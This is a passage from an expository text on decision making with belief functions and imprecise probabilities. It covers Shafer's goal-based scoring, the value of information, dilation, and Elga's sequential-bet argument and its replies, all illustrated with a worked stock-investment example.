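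## Shafer's own proposal: scoring options by goals

The pessimism index and the pignistic probability both take the utilities of the outcomes as given. Shafer doubted that people have such utilities. In *Constructive decision theory*, the paper he drafted in 1982, he proposed scoring each option by the goals it achieves and those it rules out.

### What a utility already assumes

Shafer's argument starts from a difficulty that Savage noticed in his own theory. When we assign a utility to an outcome, we tacitly judge the probabilities of what could follow it. In Denœux's example, someone deciding what a new car is worth to her has to consider how likely she is to lose her licence or become too ill to drive.

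Suppose she gives owning the car a utility of 60. When asked for more detail, she gives 80 to owning it and being able to drive and 10 to owning it and being unable to drive, and she puts the probability of being able to drive at 0.9. The average is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73, which contradicts the 60. She can change the 60 to 73, but more detail could contradict the 80 too, since it depends on where she will work and what fuel will cost.

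Shafer calls this "the problem of small worlds". A small world is the limited list of states and outcomes that someone uses to analyse a decision. Savage restricted his theory to small worlds. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage called applying it anywhere else "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous", yet modern Bayesians treat the theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

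Shafer thinks people construct their utilities when a decision comes up, just as they construct their probabilities. If so, it may be impossible to make sure that utilities constructed from a short description agree with those constructed from a longer one. The problem might be harmless if people already had a complete set of utilities in their heads, because the car's utility would then be a correct average over everything that could follow, and an analyst would only have to ask for it.

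In *Savage Revisited*, which grew out of the paper's appendix, Shafer (1986) concludes that any Bayesian expected-utility calculation is an argument by analogy to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. In his view, the analogy is convincing for some decisions, but a different argument is better for others.

The difficulty is worse for someone who uses belief functions. If the evidence gives an interval of [0.8, 1] for the buyer being able to drive, owning the car is worth anything from 66 to 80. To assign it a single utility of 73, she would have to implicitly choose a probability that she had declined to name.

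### Adopting goals

Shafer's remedy is to count only the results a person has decided to value. A *goal* is a result, such as a return of at least 30, that she chooses to value regardless of what else happens. Formally, it is a set of possibilities in the frame. The frame now describes how things may turn out, including what happens to her, so it covers both the states and the outcomes of the usual theory. Each option has its own mass function on this frame.

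In his later account, Shafer argues that value, like belief, usually has limited detail, and that we can't distribute it over ever more finely described outcomes. Goals therefore let people score an action without worrying about "the price of beans in China". This approach doesn't assume that people already have fully detailed goals in mind. The psychologist David Krantz and Howard Kunreuther made a similar proposal in 2007 without using belief functions, and Shafer finds their version very persuasive.

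Splitting a possibility does not change a goal, because the goal contains both halves. The Mars split therefore leaves the investor's scores unchanged, though it reversed her choice between f₁ and f₄ under Smets's rule.

Goals can still depend on assumptions about the future. Someone may want a return of 70 because it would pay for a particular house, and she should reconsider the goal if the house is sold to someone else. But she has not claimed that the goal's value is an average over everything that could happen to the house, so describing those possibilities at greater length would not reveal that she miscalculated it.

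### Why nested goals cannot conflict

Two goals are consistent if some possibility satisfies both. New information can make consistent goals inconsistent. A person looking for a flat may want a garden and a short walk to work, and then learn that no flat near her work has a garden. She can still achieve either goal, but not both.

This cannot happen if the goals are *nested*, meaning that for any two of them, one contains the other. For example, any return of at least 70 is also a return of at least 30. News about the economy may make 70 unattainable, but as long as both goals are possible, achieving the harder one always achieves the easier one.

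The score is useless for choosing between options if someone gives equal weight to two directly opposed goals, A and not-A. Every option gets the same total, because whatever helps one goal hurts the other by the same amount.

When goals are consistent but not nested, Shafer's formula (derived below) can fail in a less obvious way, by giving a higher score to an option that achieves fewer goals on average. Suppose an option is certain to achieve exactly two of three equally important goals, but nobody knows which two. Each goal then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, so the option scores 3. Another option is certain to achieve the first goal, has a known chance of 0.55 of achieving the second, and cannot achieve the third. It scores 2 + 1.1 = 3.1, although it achieves only 1.55 goals on average. Nested goals avoid this mistake, so they are safer even when no conflict is apparent.

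### Deriving the score

The simplest case is an option f whose result is certain to lie in some set of possibilities F. The option *achieves* a goal if every possibility in F satisfies the goal, and *precludes* it if none does. Otherwise the goal remains open. The option's score is the number of goals it achieves minus the number it precludes.

If some goals matter more than others, each goal Gᵢ gets a weight wᵢ, and the score becomes the weight of the goals achieved minus the weight of the goals precluded.

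Usually the result of an option is uncertain, and its mass function has several focal sets. We then average over them. A goal contributes its weight to the achieved total whenever the focal set lies inside it, and the total mass of those focal sets is the belief in the goal. So

Expected weight achieved = the sum of wᵢ × Bel(Gᵢ) over all goals

A goal counts as precluded whenever the focal set lies wholly outside it. The total mass of those focal sets is the belief in not-Gᵢ, which equals 1 − Pl(Gᵢ). So

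Expected weight precluded = the sum of wᵢ × (1 − Pl(Gᵢ)) over all goals

Subtracting the second from the first gives the sum of wᵢ × (Bel(Gᵢ) + Pl(Gᵢ)), minus the sum of the weights. The sum of the weights is the same for every option and cannot affect the ranking, so Shafer's score drops it:

Score(f) = the sum of wᵢ × (Bel(Gᵢ) + Pl(Gᵢ)) over all goals

Here Bel and Pl come from the mass function of option f.

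### A single goal

With one goal, an option's score is proportional to Bel + Pl, which is twice the midpoint of its belief interval. Suppose one option has an interval of [0.4, 0.7] for achieving the goal and another has a known chance of 0.5. Bel + Pl is 1.1 for the first and 1 for the second, so the first ranks higher even though the intervals overlap.

The width of the interval does not affect the score. A bet on heads scores 1 whether the coin is a thoroughly tested fair one or a bent one that nobody has tossed, although Shafer wanted his intervals to distinguish the two. Bets on red and on black in Ellsberg's three-colour urn also score equally.

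Someone who scores several bets separately by their midpoints can also choose badly. Suppose she has no evidence about which of three scenarios will occur. A ticket that wins a prize in one particular scenario scores 1, and a known 40% chance of the same prize scores 0.8. She would therefore exchange three such chances, one at a time, for tickets on the three scenarios. The tickets win exactly one prize in total, but the chances would have won 1.2 on average. She can avoid this loss by scoring each set of three together, with three equally weighted goals: winning at least one prize, at least two, and all three. The chances then score 2.4 and the tickets 2.

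### Applying the score to f₁ and f₄

Suppose the investor adopts three goals: a return of at least 25, at least 30 and at least 70. Stock f₁ pays 37, 25 and 23 in the three scenarios, and f₄ pays 22, 76 and 25. With equal weights, the focal sets give these counts:

| Focal set | Mass | f₁ achieves | f₁ precludes | f₄ achieves | f₄ precludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
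| {1, 2} | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole frame | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected number | | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Stock f₁ is ahead on both counts. Working goal by goal gives the same ranking:

| Goal | f₁: interval | f₁: Bel + Pl | f₄: interval | f₄: Bel + Pl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 25 | [0.6, 0.9] | 1.5 | [0.1, 0.6] | 0.7 |
| At least 30 | [0.4, 0.9] | 1.3 | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 |
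| At least 70 | [0, 0] | 0 | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 |
| Total, equal weights | | 2.8 | | 1.7 |

The investor buys f₁. If she gives the third goal a weight of w and the others a weight of 1, f₁ still scores 2.8, while f₄ scores 1.2 + 0.5w. She then buys f₄ if w is above 3.2.

The Hurwicz rule with α = 0.5 favoured f₄ when utility equalled money. The result differs here because of how the investor values the payoffs. When goals are nested, an option's goal score is always twice its Hurwicz score for α = 0.5, provided that an outcome's utility is the total weight of the goals it satisfies. With utility defined this way, 76 is worth 3 and 37 is worth 2, so the large payoff of f₄ counts for much less than it does in money. If the investor instead had an equally weighted goal for every whole number from 1 to 76, f₁ would score 64.6 and f₄ would score 71.6, so she would buy f₄.

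Under some compatible probabilities, f₄ achieves more goals on average than f₁. For example, if the scenarios have probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, f₁ achieves 1.3 goals on average and f₄ achieves 1.6.

### When beliefs are ordinary probabilities

With ordinary probabilities, belief equals plausibility, so each goal contributes 2 × wᵢ × P(Gᵢ). If the utility of a possibility is the total weight of the goals it satisfies, then the sum of wᵢ × P(Gᵢ) over the goals is the expected utility. The score is twice that sum, so it ranks options as a Bayesian with that utility function would.

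For example, f₁ has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in the three scenarios, and f₄ has utilities of 0, 3 and 1. If the scenarios have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the expected utility is 1.4 for f₁ and 0.8 for f₄. The score is 2.8 for f₁ and 1.6 for f₄. Counting precluded goals adds nothing here, because every possibility either satisfies a given goal or rules it out.

### Should achieved and precluded goals count equally?

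When the evidence does not establish whether a goal would be achieved or precluded, the score places it halfway between the two. This is simple and symmetrical, but the evidence does not require it. Denœux presents the score as one of the simplest ways to evaluate an option and gives no axioms for it.

A person could weight the two counts differently. The most cautious policy is to count only achieved goals, which gives no credit for goals that remain open, and the most optimistic is to count only precluded goals, which penalises an option only for goals it makes impossible. An especially strong dislike of ruling goals out favours f₄, which keeps a return of 70 possible, though someone with this attitude may think of herself as cautious.

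Denœux suggests a partial ranking that doesn't require weighing achieved goals against precluded ones. One option ranks at least as high as another if it achieves at least as many goals and precludes no more. With equal weights, f₁ ranks at least as high as f₄, so the investor can buy f₁ however she balances the two counts. If the third goal has a weight above 1.4, f₁ still achieves more but also precludes more, so the partial ranking no longer orders the two stocks. Between 1.4 and 3.2, the choice of f₁ depends on how she balances the counts. If a precluded goal counted twice as much as an achieved one, f₄ would win above a weight of 2.3 instead of 3.2.

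### Choosing the goals and their weights

The investor also has to justify her goals. If she raises the middle one from 30 to 40, f₁ can no longer achieve it, and with equal weights f₄ scores higher than f₁, 1.7 to 1.5. This result is reasonable if she owes someone 40, but not if she chose 40 only because it is a round number. Differences in payoff that do not cross a goal's threshold also do not affect the score. Adding 1 to every payoff of f₁ leaves its score unchanged, although it makes the stock better.

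Simple choices with known chances can help her set the weights. Suppose the first two goals matter equally to her. She can ask herself whether she would give up a sure return of 35 for a 38% chance of at least 70 and a return below 25 otherwise. If she refuses, her weight for the third goal is below about 3.2, and f₁ scores higher. This is much like the standard method for finding utilities, so she still has to compare outcomes, but only the few results she has decided to care about.

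The method works best when the goals come naturally from the task. In Denœux's example, a program classifies an object that belongs to one of three classes. It may name one class, two or all three, and it should include the right class while keeping the list short. The nested goals are to include the right class in a list of one, of at most two, and of at most three. Their weights are 1, 1 and 2, because including the right class matters most.

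The evidence puts a mass of 0.6 on classes {1, 2}, 0.2 on {2, 3} and 0.2 on all three. Naming classes 1 and 2 can achieve only the second and third goals, which have a total weight of 3. The belief that the list contains the right class is 0.6 and the plausibility is 1, so the score is 3 × (0.6 + 1) = 4.8. Naming only class 2 or all three classes scores 4, and every other list scores less. If the first two weights stay at 1, the list of classes 1 and 2 still scores highest for any third weight between 2/3 and 4, so the program's designer need not set that weight precisely.

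Denœux and Shenoy call Shafer's theory intriguing but think it needs much more work before people can apply it in many fields that already use utility theory. Their criticism is fair, even though they are proposing a rival theory. But an investor with clear goals can use the score now, provided she checks whether reasonable changes to the goals, their weights or the balance between achieved and precluded goals would reverse her choice.

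## Taking more evidence and checking a series of choices

If an investor can't rank two stocks on the evidence she has, learning more about the economy before she buys may let her rank them without a pessimism index, a single probability or a list of goals. But new evidence can also widen an interval, and a series of choices that each look acceptable can leave her with less money than another series was certain to pay.

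### Finding the evidence that separates two options

We can see which evidence would help by comparing the two stocks scenario by scenario. With Denœux's payoffs, f₁ pays 15 more than f₄ in scenario 1, 51 less in scenario 2 and 2 less in scenario 3. The payoffs differ by far the most in scenario 2, so the investor should try to find out whether it will happen.

Suppose she learns that it won't. Under Dempster's rule, the 0.2 on {1, 2} moves to scenario 1 and the 0.3 on the whole frame moves to {1, 3}. The masses are now 0.6 on scenario 1, 0.1 on scenario 3 and 0.3 on {1, 3}, so

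Lower EU(f₁) = 0.6 × 37 + 0.1 × 23 + 0.3 × 23 = 31.4

Upper EU(f₄) = 0.6 × 22 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.3 × 25 = 23.2

The full intervals, [31.4, 35.6] for f₁ and [22.3, 23.2] for f₄, no longer overlap. Updating every compatible probability gives [30.0, 35.6] and [22.3, 23.5], so she buys f₁ whichever rule she uses. If she learns instead that scenario 2 will happen, she buys f₄.

A question separates two options if every answer to it leaves one of them better under all the remaining probabilities. Here are the results for all three scenarios, using Dempster's rule:

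| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Will scenario 1 happen? | f₁ ahead by 15 | f₄ ahead by 18.3 to 42.8 |
| Will scenario 2 happen? | f₄ ahead by 51 | f₁ ahead by 8.2 to 13.3 |
| Will scenario 3 happen? | f₄ ahead by 2 | from f₄ ahead by 21.7 to f₁ ahead by 15 |

The first two questions both separate the stocks. If they cost the same to answer, the question about scenario 1 is slightly better, because that is the only scenario in which f₁ pays more. The third question could leave her still unable to choose. It would be the right question if she were choosing between f₁ and f₂, since f₂ pays more in scenarios 1 and 2 and f₁ pays more in scenario 3.

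Evidence rarely rules a scenario out completely. Suppose an analyst, whose evidence is independent of the investor's, reports that scenario 2 won't happen, and the investor trusts the report to degree s. Combining it with her masses gives

Lower EU(f₁ − f₄) = −19.7 + 27.9s

This is above 0 when s is above about 0.71. If the analyst instead predicts scenario 2, a similar calculation ranks f₄ first when s is above about 0.34. An analyst she trusts to degree 0.8 would therefore settle the choice either way. One she trusts to degree 0.5 would settle it only by predicting scenario 2, and one she trusts to degree 0.3 could not settle it.

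### When waiting is worth its cost

Waiting for a definite answer about scenario 2 is itself an option. The investor would then buy f₄ if scenario 2 is coming and f₁ otherwise, which pays 76 in scenario 2, 37 in scenario 1 and 23 in scenario 3. Before any fee, this plan is worth [31.4, 55.1]. The most she should pay for the answer is the difference between the plan's value and that of the stock she would otherwise buy:

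| Rule | Best stock now | Value of waiting | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | f₁: 29.0 | 31.4 | 2.4 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | f₄: 35.8 | 43.3 | 7.5 |
| Maximax | f₄: 49.3 | 55.1 | 5.8 |
| Pignistic probability | f₄: 33.4 | 42.0 | 8.6 |

The maximin investor pays least because, in the worst cases for her plan, scenario 2 doesn't happen and she would have bought f₁ anyway.

She can also find a limit that doesn't depend on her rule for completing the ranking. The answer adds 51 × (probability of scenario 2) to the value of buying f₁ at once, and 15 × (probability of scenario 1) − 2 × (probability of scenario 3) to the value of buying f₄ at once. Without the answer, a Bayesian would buy the stock she values more, so the answer is worth the smaller of these two amounts to her. That amount ranges from 0 to about 10.3 over all the probabilities compatible with the evidence, so no Bayesian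 with such probabilities would pay 11.

For a fee between 0 and 10.3, the investor may be unable to tell from the evidence whether to wait for the answer. If the answer costs 3, waiting is better than buying f₄ at once by at least 2.2 under every compatible probability, so she can rule out buying f₄ at once, which she couldn't do before the answer was for sale. But compared with buying f₁ at once, waiting could leave her 3 worse off or 22.5 better off, so these two options are incomparable. A delay that raises the price of both stocks by 3 has the same effect as a fee of 3.

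### When news widens an interval

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose behaviour is completely unknown. A woman who has seen neither result learns only that they match. Let q be the probability that the second coin lands heads. The probability that both land heads is 0.5q, and the probability of a match is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5, so

P(fair coin landed heads, given a match) = 0.5q ÷ 0.5 = q.

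Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, updating every compatible probability widens the interval for the fair coin from [0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1]. If she had learned that the coins don't match, the updated probability would have been 1 − q and the interval would again have been [0, 1]. When the interval for a proposition widens whatever the person learns, this is called *dilation*. Gong and Meng (2017) analyse the same problem in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, but replace the second coin with a fight between a boxer and a wrestler, an example they take from the statistician Andrew Gelman.

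Dempster's rule leaves the fair coin at 1/2. Half the mass is on "the fair coin landed heads" and half on "the fair coin landed tails", and learning that the coins match only adds the second coin's result to each. But the second coin moves from [0, 1] to exactly 1/2 whether or not the coins match. Gong and Meng call this *contraction* and find it just as unsettling as dilation. They ask why the person did not exclude the other probabilities before hearing the answer, if every possible answer would exclude them.

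Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe dilation as a uniform loss of precision. In 1993 they worked out which sets of probabilities are prone to it. If the lower bound on A's probability falls when the person learns B, the distribution that gives the new bound must make A less likely after B than before. If the upper bound rises, some other distribution must make A more likely after B. Strict dilation, in which both bounds move outward, therefore requires evidence that leaves open whether B counts for or against A. For example, a match favours heads on the fair coin if q is above 1/2 and tails if q is below 1/2.

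The two tosses are independent of each other, but the fair coin's result is independent of the match only if q is exactly 1/2. Dilation seems absurd if we think of the match as irrelevant to the fair coin. Someone who knows that it is irrelevant should exclude every value of q except 1/2, and the interval then stays at 1/2.

Gong and Meng also give a medical example. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, are in a trial that randomly gives one of them treatment I and the other treatment II. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta will improve more is 1/2. Once the patients know who got which treatment, the interval widens to [0, 1], because there is no evidence about which treatment works better. The 1/2 came from the random assignment, so it no longer applies, and the wide interval fairly describes the evidence.

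### Paying to avoid information

Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out that dilation also conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, which they trace to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a final decision. A Bayesian can always ignore the information, so a plan that makes the best use of it can't have a lower expected utility than a choice made without it.

Suppose the woman with the two coins can choose between a ticket that pays 100 if the fair coin landed heads and a sure 45. At first the ticket's expected value is exactly 50, so she prefers it. Whether she then learns that the coins match or that they don't, updating every compatible probability widens that expected value to the interval [0, 100], and under maximin she takes the 45. If she foresees this, she will pay up to 5 to choose before learning whether the coins match.

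The same happens under the Hurwicz rule if α is above 0.55. An optimist with an α of 0.3 prefers a sure 55 to the ticket before she hears the answer but scores the ticket at 70 afterwards, so she too would pay to choose first. In this example, only an α of 0.5 gives the ticket the same value before and after the answer. Under maximality and E-admissibility, she doesn't have to avoid the answer, because she may keep the ticket after hearing it. But she may also give it up for the 45, and if she does so whichever answer she hears, she will lose 5 on average.

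She can prevent the loss if she can commit in advance to keeping the ticket whatever she hears. Before she hears the answer, that plan is worth 50 under every compatible probability, and if she sticks to it, hearing the answer does no harm.

Dempster's rule avoids this problem for the fair coin, but it can lead to a guaranteed loss elsewhere. The onlooker's probability for Art's pardon is 1/3 before the jailer speaks and 1/2 after he names either man. Before he speaks, she will pay 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if Art is *not* pardoned, because she values it at 66.7. After he speaks, she will pay 45 for a ticket that pays 100 if Art *is* pardoned, because she values it at 50. She has then spent 105 on two tickets that together pay 100. Pearl adds that someone whose belief will rise whatever she hears could raise it beforehand by imagining the possible answers.

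Updating every compatible probability gives the second ticket a lower value of 0, so she doesn't buy it. In the 2021 version of their paper, Gong and Meng conclude that this method cannot contract an interval or cause a sure loss, but is the most prone to dilation of the three rules they compare. The coins, like the prisoners, involve partly known chances, so the wider interval suits them too. Before asking a question, a decision-maker who uses this method should work out what she would do after each possible answer.

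### Elga's two bets

A series of choices can also go wrong when no new evidence arrives. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person has an exact probability even when the evidence seems too odd to support one. In the paper's opening example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. For the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, an interval such as [0.1, 0.8] looks more reasonable than any exact number.

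His argument uses two bets on a proposition H, offered one straight after the other:

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value if H is [0.1, 0.8] |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −10 | 15 | [−5, 12.5] |
| Second bet | 15 | −10 | [−7.5, 10] |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | [5, 5] |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | [0, 0] |

The person knows in advance that she will be offered both bets, cares only about money and won't change her opinion of H between the two offers. Elga's main premise is that she must accept at least one bet, because refusing both leaves her with 0 when she could have had a certain 5 by accepting both. She doesn't have to accept both, since someone confident of H does better with the second bet alone.

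A Bayesian always satisfies this premise. She accepts the first bet if her probability for H is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. For someone with the interval [0.1, 0.8], the result depends on how she chooses. If she judges each bet by itself, without regard to the other, the rules give these answers:

| Rule | First bet | Second bet | Can she end with neither? |
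|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | refuse | refuse | yes |
| Keep the current position unless the lower gain is at least 0 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| Hurwicz | accept if α is below 0.71 | accept if α is below 0.57 | yes, if α is above 0.71 |
| Pignistic probability | accept | accept | no |
| Expected maximal regret | accept | accept | no |
| Interval dominance, bound dominance, maximality or E-admissibility | either | either | yes |

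Elga calls the rules in the last row too permissive, because they allow a person to refuse both bets. He considers rules that always give an exact price too strict. His example is the midpoint rule, which treats [0.1, 0.8] as 0.45, so a ticket that pays 100 if H is true is worth exactly 45. He sees no reason why evidence that doesn't determine an exact probability should determine an exact price. The pignistic probability of H is also 0.45, so this objection applies to Smets's rule if rationality is supposed to require that rule. It is weaker against an investor who uses the rule, or an α of 0.5, only to reach a decision.

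Elga himself corrected the charge against maximin in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), accepting an argument that Teddy Seidenfeld had pressed on him and that Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich published independently. A maximin chooser who looks ahead reasons backwards from the second bet. If she has accepted the first, adding the second raises her lower value from −5 to 5, so she will accept it. If she has refused the first, she will refuse the second too and end with 0. She therefore accepts both bets and gains 5. The same reasoning keeps a Hurwicz chooser with any α from refusing both bets. A maximin chooser refuses both only if she judges each one as if the other did not exist.

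Even if Elga's conclusion is correct, it does not determine what probability the investor should give scenario 2. He allows that several exact distributions may be reasonable on the same evidence and requires only that a person have one of them.

### Replies to Elga

Isaac Levi accepts that refusing both bets can be rational. Elga reports that Levi sees no obligation to use the same distribution for two separate decisions, and thinks such an obligation would make probability judgements too rigid over time. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it. Chandler replies that Elga has not established his claims about his principle of sequential choice.

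Levi's answer is hard to accept for someone who knows about both bets from the start. She can treat the series as one choice among four plans: take neither bet, only the first, only the second, or both. Taking both beats taking neither by 5 under every probability, so maximality and E-admissibility rule out taking neither. The other three plans remain, since taking only the first is best if the probability of H is below 0.4, taking only the second is best if it is above 0.6, and taking both is best in between.

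But she may not carry out the plan. If she refuses the first bet because she intends to take the second, she will later face a bet worth [−7.5, 10], which she is free to refuse. Accepting the first bet is safer, because she will then have followed one of the three acceptable plans whatever she does about the second.

Another reply lets past choices constrain later ones. Elga considers three versions:

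- *Narrowing*. Acting changes the person's probabilities. If she refuses the first bet, her interval for H shrinks to [0.6, 0.8], and she accepts the second. Elga objects that this makes opinions depend on actions that are no evidence for them. Someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.
- *Planning*. Refusing the first bet commits her to accepting the second, while her opinion of H stays the same.
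- *Judging the sequence*. Each refusal is acceptable by itself, but the series of two refusals is irrational.

Elga argues against both planning and judging the sequence by imagining Sally, who cares only about money. In one case she has refused the first bet and is now considering the second. In another, she was never offered the first. Accepting or refusing the second bet has the same consequences in both cases, so Elga concludes that the same choices must be rational for her in both. He sees no reason why she must keep a plan if she doesn't mind breaking it. Defenders of "resolute choice", such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reply that people who keep their plans satisfy more of their desires.

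The investor can run into the same difficulty with stocks. If she owns f₁, maximality lets her exchange it for f₄, because the two are incomparable. It then lets her exchange f₄ for a version of f₁ that pays 5 less in every scenario, because those two are also incomparable. After both exchanges, she is certain to receive 5 less than if she had kept f₁. A rule that gives each stock a single fixed score would have prevented at least one of the exchanges. Under maximality, she can protect herself by remembering what she has given up and refusing to end up with anything worse.

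Elga is right that her record doesn't change what the last exchange pays. But the evidence permits her to refuse that exchange, so following the record never requires her to act against the evidence. She needs some way to pick between incomparable options, and avoiding a certain loss over the whole series is a good one. This gives her a workable policy, but it doesn't prove that rationality *requires* her to keep the record, which is what Elga asks a defender of intervals to show.

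### Seidenfeld's case for E-admissibility over maximin

Looking ahead stops the maximin chooser from refusing both of Elga's bets, but it doesn't solve all her problems with sequences. In 1988, Seidenfeld compared two ways of departing from expected utility. One gives up the requirement of a complete ranking, as E-admissibility does. The other, which includes maximin, keeps a complete ranking but gives up *independence*, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom about mixing two lotteries with a third. According to an *Editors note* that followed his article, Seidenfeld concluded that it is better to give up the complete ranking, because giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequences of choices.

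Suppose a person knows nothing about whether A is true, and someone is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, she gets a ticket that pays 100 if A is false. If it lands heads, she can choose between a sure 40 and a ticket that pays 100 if A is true.

Before the toss, planning to take the ticket on A gives her an expected 50 whether A is true or false. Planning to take the 40 gives her an expected 20 if A is true and 70 if it is false. Under maximin she therefore prefers the plan to take the ticket, because its lower value is 50 and the other plan's is 20. But once the coin has landed heads, the ticket on A has a lower value of 0, so under maximin she takes the 40. If she foresees this before the toss, she expects to follow the plan with the lower value of 20, and she would pay up to 30 to have someone else commit her to taking the ticket.

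Now let p be a definite probability for A. Before the toss, the plan to take the ticket is worth 50 and the plan to take the 40 is worth 70 − 50p. After heads, the ticket is worth 100p and the sure amount is worth 40. In both cases, the ticket option is worth more when p is above 0.4 and the sure amount option is worth more when p is below 0.4. The ranking under each distribution is therefore the same before and after the toss, so the same two options are E-admissible both times. The person may take either, and E-admissibility never requires her to abandon her plan.

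In his correction, Elga mentions a related problem with maximin, which he traces to a later article by Seidenfeld. The rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. The ticket on the fair coin is an example. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* suggests Seidenfeld's 1988 argument for anyone who denies that guaranteed losses matter much.

The argument is a good reason not to apply maximin afresh at each step of a long series. It also counts against other Hurwicz rules, apart from special cases, because they too can rank the same options differently before and after a coin toss. A person who applies E-admissibility step by step may still refuse both of Elga's bets or accept both exchanges of stock, so she has to compare whole plans as well.
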